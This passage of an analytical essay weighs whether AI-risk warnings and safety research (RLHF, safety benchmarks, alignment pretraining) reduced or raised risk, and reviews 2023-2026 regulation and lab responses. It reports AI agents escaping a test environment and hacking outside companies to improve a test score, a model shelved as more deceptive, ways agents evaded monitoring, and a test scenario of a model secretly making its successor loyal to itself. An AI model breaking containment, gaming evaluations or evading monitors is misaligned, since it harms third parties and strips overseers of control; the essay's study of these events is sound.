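Some people who worry about AI welcome security framing because security agencies have money, secret intelligence and legal powers that other regulators lack. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that measures a state takes to protect itself can protect everyone. A government that fears biological terrorism might require labs to remove dangerous knowledge from their models. A government that fears Chinese spies might require labs to guard their models better, which would also keep the models away from criminals.

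They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, arguing that the United States gave up its programme partly to stop such weapons from spreading to its adversaries. The international convention came afterwards. If they are right, one of the cases Sears counts as a success for humanity began with national self-interest. The Soviet Union's cheating shows the limits of this approach, but a world with one large secret programme was probably safer than a world with several.

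Treating AI as a security matter helps when it leads to measures that restrain a country's own labs, such as rules against theft, tests for biological misuse and controls on runaway systems. It does not help when officials use the same threat to justify subsidies, faster deployment or the removal of state laws. People who warn governments about AI can ask for restraints, but they cannot prevent officials from choosing the other measures.

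Rules made under security powers can also disappear quickly. Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report on their most powerful models and share the results of safety tests. Because Biden relied on an executive order instead of waiting for Congress to pass a new law, Trump could revoke it on his first day back in office.

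## Has safety research made AI more dangerous?

Some safety research has probably made AI more dangerous by making it more useful, which brings more powerful systems closer. Many people who warned about AI wanted technical research more than any other response, because it might make AI safe without governments having to agree on anything. But an AI that reliably does what people want is also a better product. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that safety researchers developed and OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. Warnings might also do harm more directly, because AI models learn from text that describes AI as dangerous.

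### Where human feedback training came from

People often can't define a good answer, but they can usually say which of two answers is better. RLHF makes use of this in four steps:

1. A model makes two attempts at a task.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. A second model learns from many such choices to predict what people will prefer, and gives each new attempt a score.
4. The first model practises until its attempts score highly.

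In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the method to teach programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared clips one or two seconds long, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). They judged less than 1% of what the programs did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a new behaviour. With a language model, people compare written answers instead of clips.

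The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, included Dario Amodei and Shane Legg, who both feared an AI catastrophe. Paul Christiano saw RLHF as a first step. He expected simple versions to run into trouble with very capable AI, because people cannot always tell whether an action will have good consequences, and because an AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough not to. He wanted to work on those problems, but most researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical in the first place.

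RLHF turned out to be very practical. By August 2025, it and similar methods were the "de facto cornerstone" of the training stage that aligns a language model with its developers' intentions, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025).

In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reached ChatGPT. He says that ChatGPT took ideas from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with RLHF to follow instructions, and much of its code from WebGPT, which looked up answers online. One of WebGPT's developers had presented it as a safety project, arguing that a model that could check its facts would be more honest.

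Safety researchers had a similar role at rival labs. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis had thought the method was too easy to work, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." In its first paper, Anthropic presented its attempt to build a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment.

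### Did RLHF speed AI up?

Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that RLHF had made little commercial difference so far. Companies could get nearly the same result by training models to imitate good answers, and they would have adopted RLHF anyway once it affected their profits. He guessed that his work at OpenAI, which included some early language model training, had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thought this work might have brought powerful AI closer by a few days. In return, researchers could see how a basic method failed in practice and start on the harder problems.

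Habryka replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's effect on investment. He estimated the effect of the release as a whole at eight to sixteen weeks, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. He said that no lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF independently, apart from Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. DeepMind had also used it for Sparrow, but under Irving, which supports Habryka's point that the method spread through a small group of people.

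The nearest thing to a test is a comparison of two versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano saw only a modest improvement. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two, and comparing typical answers is a poor measure of how often a chatbot will do something outrageous.

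Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for its hostile replies, showed what happened without RLHF. But it was only an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and another participant in the discussion thought the company had just trained the chatbot badly. Ngo sides with Habryka. He cites OpenAI's report that people preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model to those from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger, though he accepts that this result may be inflated because the small model was trained on the preferences of the same group of raters.

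RLHF was probably more important for making chatbots behave acceptably than for making them more capable. That could still matter a great deal commercially, since Google had held back its own chatbot partly because its responses were too toxic.

One commenter objected that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had achieved nothing. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters a lot. This is true of the harm as well as the benefit. If safety researchers developed RLHF two years early, they had two more years to study its faults, while companies had the same extra time to sell the products it made possible. Whether this was worthwhile depends on which group made better use of the time.

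#### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang, a stock of unused potential that somebody could later exploit all at once. People would have underestimated language models for longer, then rushed to catch up when they discovered their mistake. He thought it much safer if the decisive training run costs $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because at $1 billion a developer could quickly spend ten times more.

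Ngo finds this kind of argument too convenient. People who cared about safety used it to justify faster progress on algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. If they speed up everything, nothing is left to limit progress. He recalls Sam Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce a future overhang of computing power. Ngo stopped believing this was Altman's motive when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add computing power.

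The argument could still hold for some inputs to AI despite Altman's plans. But those plans are a good reason to ask anyone who makes the argument which input will still be scarce, and for how long.

#### Helping to sell a dangerous product

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks alignment work can increase the risk even when it succeeds. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he calls it "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it to make AI acceptable to customers and governments. Nobody has the same incentive to pay for protection against what terrorists or hostile armies could do with powerful AI. Alignment offers little protection against them, since they can build or modify their own models. Nielsen believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes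 he is wrong.

Nielsen's conclusion depends on which danger is greater. He accepts that alignment work reduces some risks, including loss of control in the short term, but he thinks the fundamental problem is the destructive power that AI gives to whoever has it. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI has more reason to accept some acceleration in order to learn how to control it.

#### Building larger models for safety's sake

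Christiano thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was about their part in training large language models, not about RLHF. According to Ngo, Amodei led the effort to scale up to GPT-3 and justified it largely as a way to help alignment research. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Ngo believes Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

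Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased AI investment more than ChatGPT did. So although he and Christiano disagreed about RLHF, they agreed that larger models had mattered a great deal. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to build larger models, so it is unclear how much the safety argument contributed to that decision.

### When safety tests measure capability

Warnings also give people a reason to describe ordinary AI research as safety research, because donors who fear AI fund safety work and companies want to look responsible. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, measured anything besides general ability.

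They collected the scores of 26 chat models, including Llama 3, on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and reduced each model's results to a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Higher scores mean greater safety in every row of the table.

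| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Being as accurate as it is confident | 20% |
| Resisting tricks that people write to get around safeguards | −31% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

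Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. Some were more closely correlated with capability than ordinary capability benchmarks were with each other (68% on average). A company could raise its score on these safety benchmarks just by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues did not show that work on these benchmarks made AI more capable, since larger models may do better at most things. A property that correlates highly with capability, such as avoiding common misconceptions, can still be important, but it will probably improve anyway, so safety researchers could do more good elsewhere. The last rows of the table are more worrying, because more capable models did worse on them. These figures describe the models of 2024, and Ren and colleagues advised developers to repeat the measurements as training methods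 changed.

### Can writing about dangerous AI make AI dangerous?

A warning could also make AI more dangerous even if nobody acts on it. Language models learn by predicting huge amounts of text, including novels about murderous computers and papers on how AI might deceive its makers. A model that is then told it is an AI assistant may behave like the AIs described in that text.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), far fewer than the leading models have. One learned from ordinary text, mostly from the web. Another learned from ordinary text with most of the material about AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's invented documents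 showed AI systems misbehaving, while the other's showed them facing similar temptations and behaving well.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with one acceptable action and one misaligned action, meaning one that goes against what the developers intend. In one situation, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The invented documents covered only 2,671 of the situations, so that the researchers could test whether any effect carried over to the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

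| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the model with ordinary training was not much better than chance. The bad examples only moved its score from slightly below 50% to about 50%, and had no effect in the other situations. The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to the other situations.

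The researchers then gave all four models the same further training to turn them into assistants. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary training. The model that had seen bad examples now did better than the ordinary one too. It may be easier to train a model out of bad behaviour it can already recognize. But when the researchers added bad examples only near the end of the original training, the harm lasted.

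These results come from simple multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right answer may still act differently on real tasks. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once and did not use the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that is now common at leading labs. Good examples also failed to prevent "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow kind of harmful data starts to misbehave much more widely.

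#### Good examples or silence?

The experiment supports adding good examples much more clearly than it supports keeping quiet about the danger. Removing text about AI cut the misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, while adding good examples cut them to 9% without removing any warnings. The filter flagged about 9% of the main training text, including general discussion of AI and stories about villains such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as well as warnings. Those stories would remain in the training text even if everyone who fears AI stopped writing about it.

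Many of the good examples also show an AI considering deceiving people or seizing power and explaining why it won't. The researchers based the test situations on safety writing, including *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI escaping control. Someone had to describe these dangers before anyone could write examples of an AI resisting them.

Developers can also add the examples themselves, even late in training. When the examples were included only in the last 1% of the original training, with less than a tenth as many invented documents, the finished assistant chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. Average scores on capability tests fell by two to four percentage points.

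The case for removing some specific information from training text is stronger. Detailed accounts of how labs monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when it is not being monitored. Tice and colleagues suggest filtering these accounts out, which a developer can do without stopping people from publishing them.

### Which safety research carries the most risk?

Safety research is most likely to speed up AI development when it removes an obstacle to selling AI or to using it for AI research. Ngo sees this danger in scalable oversight, which is research on how to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily check. Labs find it hard to train models on tasks with no checkable answer, so a better way to grade such work could also make models more capable. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists building automated alignment researchers among strategies that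 may repeat past mistakes. An AI that is good at alignment research will probably be good at other AI research too.

The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team replied to Ngo that alignment progress will almost inevitably help sell AI, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, though this does not settle whether the work is harmful overall. The team head also pointed out that today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and that people can read a rough account of the models' reasoning in plain language. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but he credited luck more than good research. He also says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

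RLHF seems to have lost so little time that a modest safety benefit would outweigh the loss. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% and each lost year adds two percentage points. If RLHF brought AGI forward by eight weeks, it added about 0.3 points, and it would have to reduce the risk by about 1.5%, from 20.3% to 20%, to make up for this. If it also brought in one more competitor, adding another three points, it would have to reduce the risk by about 14%, from 23.3% to 20%. RLHF's effect on the race therefore matters much more than the eight weeks lost.

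Other safety work gives companies less reason to hurry. Removing knowledge of biological weapons from a model does not make it better at most paid work, and Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the danger from such knowledge grows as models improve. Adding good examples to the training text made the models slightly less capable. Nielsen would still point out that a safer AI may be easier to sell, and states may deploy a technology sooner once it seems safer, as they do in Stafford and colleagues' model.

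Automated alignment research could have a much larger effect than RLHF, for better or worse. RLHF made one generation of models more useful, but AI that can do research could speed up the development of every later generation. The guesses that RLHF sped up AI development by a few days or weeks therefore give little idea of how much automated research might speed it up.

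## What have warnings done to reduce risk, and what opposition have they provoked?

Warnings have helped bring about government tests of AI systems, a few binding laws and some restraint by the labs. They were seldom the only cause. The labs changed their behaviour most in 2026, after OpenAI's systems broke into other companies' computers. Investors and technology companies have spent heavily to keep the rules weak, but they would probably have fought many of the same rules even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

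The table covers the main measures since 2023. Its third column is a judgement, since several causes usually came together.

| Measure | Legally binding? | Main cause | What labs do differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institutes, 2023 | No | Warnings, after ChatGPT | Let officials test their models |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI, 2024 | Yes | ChatGPT and an existing draft law | Assess serious risks and report incidents |
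| California's SB 53, 2025 | Yes | Warnings | Publish safety plans and report incidents |
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | No | Incidents | Stopped some training for days or weeks |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | No | Poor test results | Gave up a planned release |
| Outside assessors, 2026 | No | Incidents and warnings | Give outsiders access like that of staff |
| White House accord, 2026 | No | Incidents and warnings | Must still appoint auditors |

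### From the 2023 letters to government testing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no leading lab agreed to the pause. Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is reasonable for technical research, but the letter also asked for regulators, audits and liability rules, and governments could have used six months to work on those.

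The letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction that followed in May had more influence on governments. In April the investor Ian Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". In June the British government put him in charge of its new taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. His appointment suggests that the government did not see AI only as a business opportunity. However, ministers had announced the taskforce before they appointed Hogarth, and at first they also wanted it to help Britain develop its own AI. The warnings probably influenced the taskforce's work more than the decision to create it.

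In the United States, evidence of what AI could do eventually persuaded an administration that had dismissed the warnings. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, this led the administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. By August it had a framework under which companies can submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) notes that companies don't have to take part.

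### Binding rules and the fight over SB 1047

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, two years before the letters, and wrote it mainly with uses such as hiring software and facial recognition in mind. Lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT drew wide attention to such models. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted the developers of these models to regulate themselves. The warnings may have helped supporters of binding rules keep those rules in the law.

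According to The Next Web, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think such tests fall under an exemption for research. If they are right, the law does not cover one of the places where a dangerous system is most likely to appear first.

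The connection to warnings is much clearer in California, where Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced SB 1047 in 2024 with the support of the Center for AI Safety's political arm. The bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

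The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. They argued that the federal government should set safety rules for the most powerful models, or that developers could not be responsible for everything other people did with models the developers had given away. The second objection is serious, because nobody can shut down copies of a model that strangers have already downloaded. Some opponents also made less fair claims, such as telling founders of small companies that they might go to prison, based on a perjury clause that legislators later removed.

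OpenAI opposed the bill even though Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency the year before. Musk supported it, and Anthropic said after some amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. So labs that had given similar warnings disagreed about what should follow from them.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He said it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a weaker law, SB 53, which drew on advice from experts he had appointed after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, but not to hire outside auditors. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025. The leading labs had already published safety policies, so SB 53 mostly made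 existing promises binding, which prevents a company from quietly dropping its plan when a rival gets ahead.

#### Money and the attempt to block state laws

In August 2025 opponents of state regulation started Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. Its donors included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's safety law and was running for Congress. (The other side has money too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.)

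The Trump administration has tried to get rid of the state laws altogether. After the Senate refused to ban them, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* summarizes a later proposal that would override state AI laws. A single strict federal law could well be better than fifty different ones, but this proposal would not create a new federal body to make or enforce replacements. In July 2026 it was still only a proposal.

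### What OpenAI did after its agents escaped

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Modal Labs and the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August the company announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning.

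OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection, and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorized tasks. The decision is probably the best evidence that a lab will give up a product for safety. OpenAI did not sacrifice much, however, since it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and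 released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Warnings alone had not made OpenAI do these things. On 29 September, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the agents began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The earlier warnings may still have affected how people understood the attack. A company that had never heard of loss of control might have closed the hole in its test environment and resumed training the same day. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra for failing alignment tests only because people who feared misaligned AI had developed such tests.

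### Coxon's resignation and the call to slow down

By late summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international system for slowing AI development. They wrote that competition was too intense for any lab to slow down alone. On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer.

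Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation in seven posts on 8 September, after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

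#### Why this warning spread

Within days, Coxon's announcement had more than 100 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it to a very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike's post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's announcement of his resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million. Coxon was less senior than Leike, and his argument was not obviously new.

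Lichtenberg suggests that people were more willing to listen because they were already angry about data centres. In one survey, 64% opposed building them rapidly and 77% worried about electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. This opposition could also slow AI down, though it stems more from electricity bills than from warnings about extinction.

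His other explanation is an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread true or false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was right. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* gives more weight to the attack on Hugging Face and to Anthropic's report that users had sought help with research that could help make biological weapons.

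Some politicians reacted at once. Even Senator Ted Cruz, a critic of AI regulation, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

#### How the other labs answered

Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob*. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps:

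1. Every leading lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei said he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, when it began helping to build its own successors, and because a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. Both reasons are about events, so the essay is better evidence for the influence of incidents than of warnings.

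Within 24 hours the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him. Altman also said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing because of safety concerns. But agreeing in public required little of them, since none promised to slow down alone. The Council on Foreign Relations compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma and notes that AI shares fell that week, which shows how investors might react to a company that did slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, racing can remain stable even when both firms would be better off pacing themselves.

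Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a race for profit was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, and a company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown than its rivals do. That is a reason for governments to set the pace, but it doesn't suggest that the danger is invented.

On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US "can't pause" because China would not. Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead and blamed the growing opposition to AI on "very negative forces", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

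#### China's reply

On 14 September, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. Chinese state media called Amodei's essay a Cold War strategy and "hypocritical and short-sighted", according to The News International's *China state media slams Anthropic's AI slowdown call as 'Cold War' strategy* (2026).

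Beijing had a specific reason to be annoyed, because Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. To a reader in Beijing, the plan was that everybody should slow down and China should stay behind. The essay made a disaster look worse, which in the racing model gives competitors a reason to slow down, but it also made a rival's victory look worse, which gives them a reason to speed up.

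Amodei could reply that the United States would never agree to slow down without a secure lead. That may be true, but it is not a reason for China to accept the bargain.

China had not rejected cooperation on safety in general. The head of its Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system for managing AI risks. Trump and Xi Jinping were already due to discuss AI later that month. The White House then took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed in his November essay. A hotline would not restrict either country's AI, but it could stop one from mistaking a runaway system for an attack by the other.

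### Auditors and assessors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September. The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing. Trump called it "morally binding", which means that nobody can enforce it in court, though it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, according to Basu.

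The accord set no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have a team that monitors model safety, an external auditor, and a published timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company could hire one on time and wait years for a report.

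Outside assessors have already received more substantial access. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, under which it can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

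In an earlier inspection, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that at first OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all. By late October, OpenAI was monitoring every such run for its most capable models. The company might have found the gap itself, but the outside researchers found it and told the public.

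Amodei says one lab's caution can spread through hiring. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's agreements with assessors came about two months after Anthropic promised to let evaluators in, which fits his account. But by then OpenAI had also signed the accord and suffered the worst incident in the industry, and either could explain the decision. Amodei admits that a company influences others most when it is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

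### Who promoted the backlash?

Soon after Coxon's resignation, many accounts on X began attacking people who warn about AI. Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX", and the White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that promoted attacks on AI safety. He sorted their posts into nine themes, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticizing METR. All nine themes had appeared before Coxon resigned, but posts on each rose sharply just afterward. Many of the most active accounts belonged to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future, and other political groups and commentators with links to the industry.

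This shows that people with money at stake helped spread the backlash, but not that they organized it. More than 100 million people had just seen an argument for AI regulation, so anyone who dislikes regulation had a reason to post that week, and criticism would have risen suddenly even without a plan. Johnston chose the accounts because they were promoting these attacks, so we can't tell from his sample how much of the wider public's criticism came from the industry. He also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, including some on the left who think the warnings are hype. Johnston founded the Midas Project, which campaigns against what it sees as misconduct by AI companies, so he is not a neutral observer. He acknowledges that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings too.

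### Does fear of superintelligence make AI less safe?

Some of the criticism deserves an answer regardless of who promotes it. In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (2026), Matthew Petti of the libertarian magazine Reason argues that fear of superintelligence is itself dangerous. He writes that lab leaders and their fiercest critics both believe superintelligence will arrive soon, and that this belief leads both groups to want very few people to control the technology. In his view, a ban on uncontrolled research would create an unaccountable monopoly, and the public would know less about what AI can do and lack the tools to defend itself against people who misuse it. If he is right, this response to the warnings increases risk instead of reducing it.

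He has a good point about defence. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, it kept a powerful hacking tool from criminals, but also from most of the people whose software contained flaws it could exploit. Whether that made the world safer depends on how quickly the defenders with access could repair widely used software and how soon somebody else would release a similar model.

He is less convincing about secrecy. Most of the safety measures that governments and labs have adopted make AI more transparent. SB 53 requires companies to publish their safety plans, and the embedded assessors publish reports that the labs cannot veto. Much of what the public knows about the attack on Hugging Face comes from METR's investigation. If nobody had feared such an attack, OpenAI would have had less reason to let outsiders investigate.

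A few companies dominate AI mainly because the most powerful models need enormous numbers of chips, not because of fear. Axios calls the current building programme the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. SB 1047 and SB 53 were both written for large developers, so they put few burdens on start-ups. But a future licence that only rich companies could afford would protect them from competition, and an agreement among the leading labs to limit how fast they develop AI might do the same. Amodei admits that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Petti is right that such an agreement would need close supervision, but he treats regulation and control by the industry as much the same thing, whereas Karpf wants regulation because he doesn't trust the industry.

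Petti also takes the hopeful ending of the *AI 2027* scenario as a statement of what the movement wants. In it, the American president takes control of all the labs and a benevolent AI eventually runs a world government. *AI 2027* says it doesn't endorse many of the actions in that ending. Still, it is fair to ask people who want AI under central control how they would prevent tyranny, and few have a detailed answer.

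The rest of the disagreement is about whether AI can escape control. Petti doubts that self-improving AI would become uncontrollable. If Petti is right, the main danger is that a government or company will abuse its power, and spreading AI widely makes sense. But if self-improving AI might become uncontrollable, every additional developer is another chance for something to go wrong. The attack on Hugging Face makes it harder to dismiss the fear of losing control as a religious belief, though it does not prove that AI could wipe out humanity.

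### Would any regulation have met the same opposition?

Much of the opposition would have appeared even without warnings about extinction. Technology companies also lobbied against a law Colorado passed in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems, and the legislature postponed it. Leading the Future was modeled on a fund that Andreessen Horowitz had also helped to pay for, which opposed strict regulation of cryptocurrency, a technology nobody had warned would cause extinction. The state laws that Congress and the White House have tried to block include rules on faked images and consumer protection.

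A company may fight the rules that its own warnings seem to call for. In September, Alex Bores complained that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits, Axios reported. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, acknowledged that it did not have such a policy yet. A company can sincerely prefer one national rule to many state rules, but defeating the state bills leaves no rule in place in the meantime.

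The warnings affected the timing and style of the opposition. Without them, there would have been no SB 1047 and no campaign against it. Nobody would have bothered to attack METR or call effective altruism a doomer cult if these groups had no influence. The attacks may also have lasting effects, because Republicans who come to see AI safety as a left-wing cause may reject measures they would otherwise have supported, including tests for biological weapons.

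Opposition counts against the warnings only if it leaves the rules weaker than they would have been without the warnings. By that standard, the defeat of SB 1047 did no harm, because California later passed SB 53 and would probably have had no law on catastrophic AI risks without the warnings. But if fear of another SB 1047 led Congress to ban state AI laws, the opposition could do harm, because the ban would also remove rules unrelated to the warnings, such as protections against fraud and discrimination.

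## How should a forecast count a response that could help or harm?

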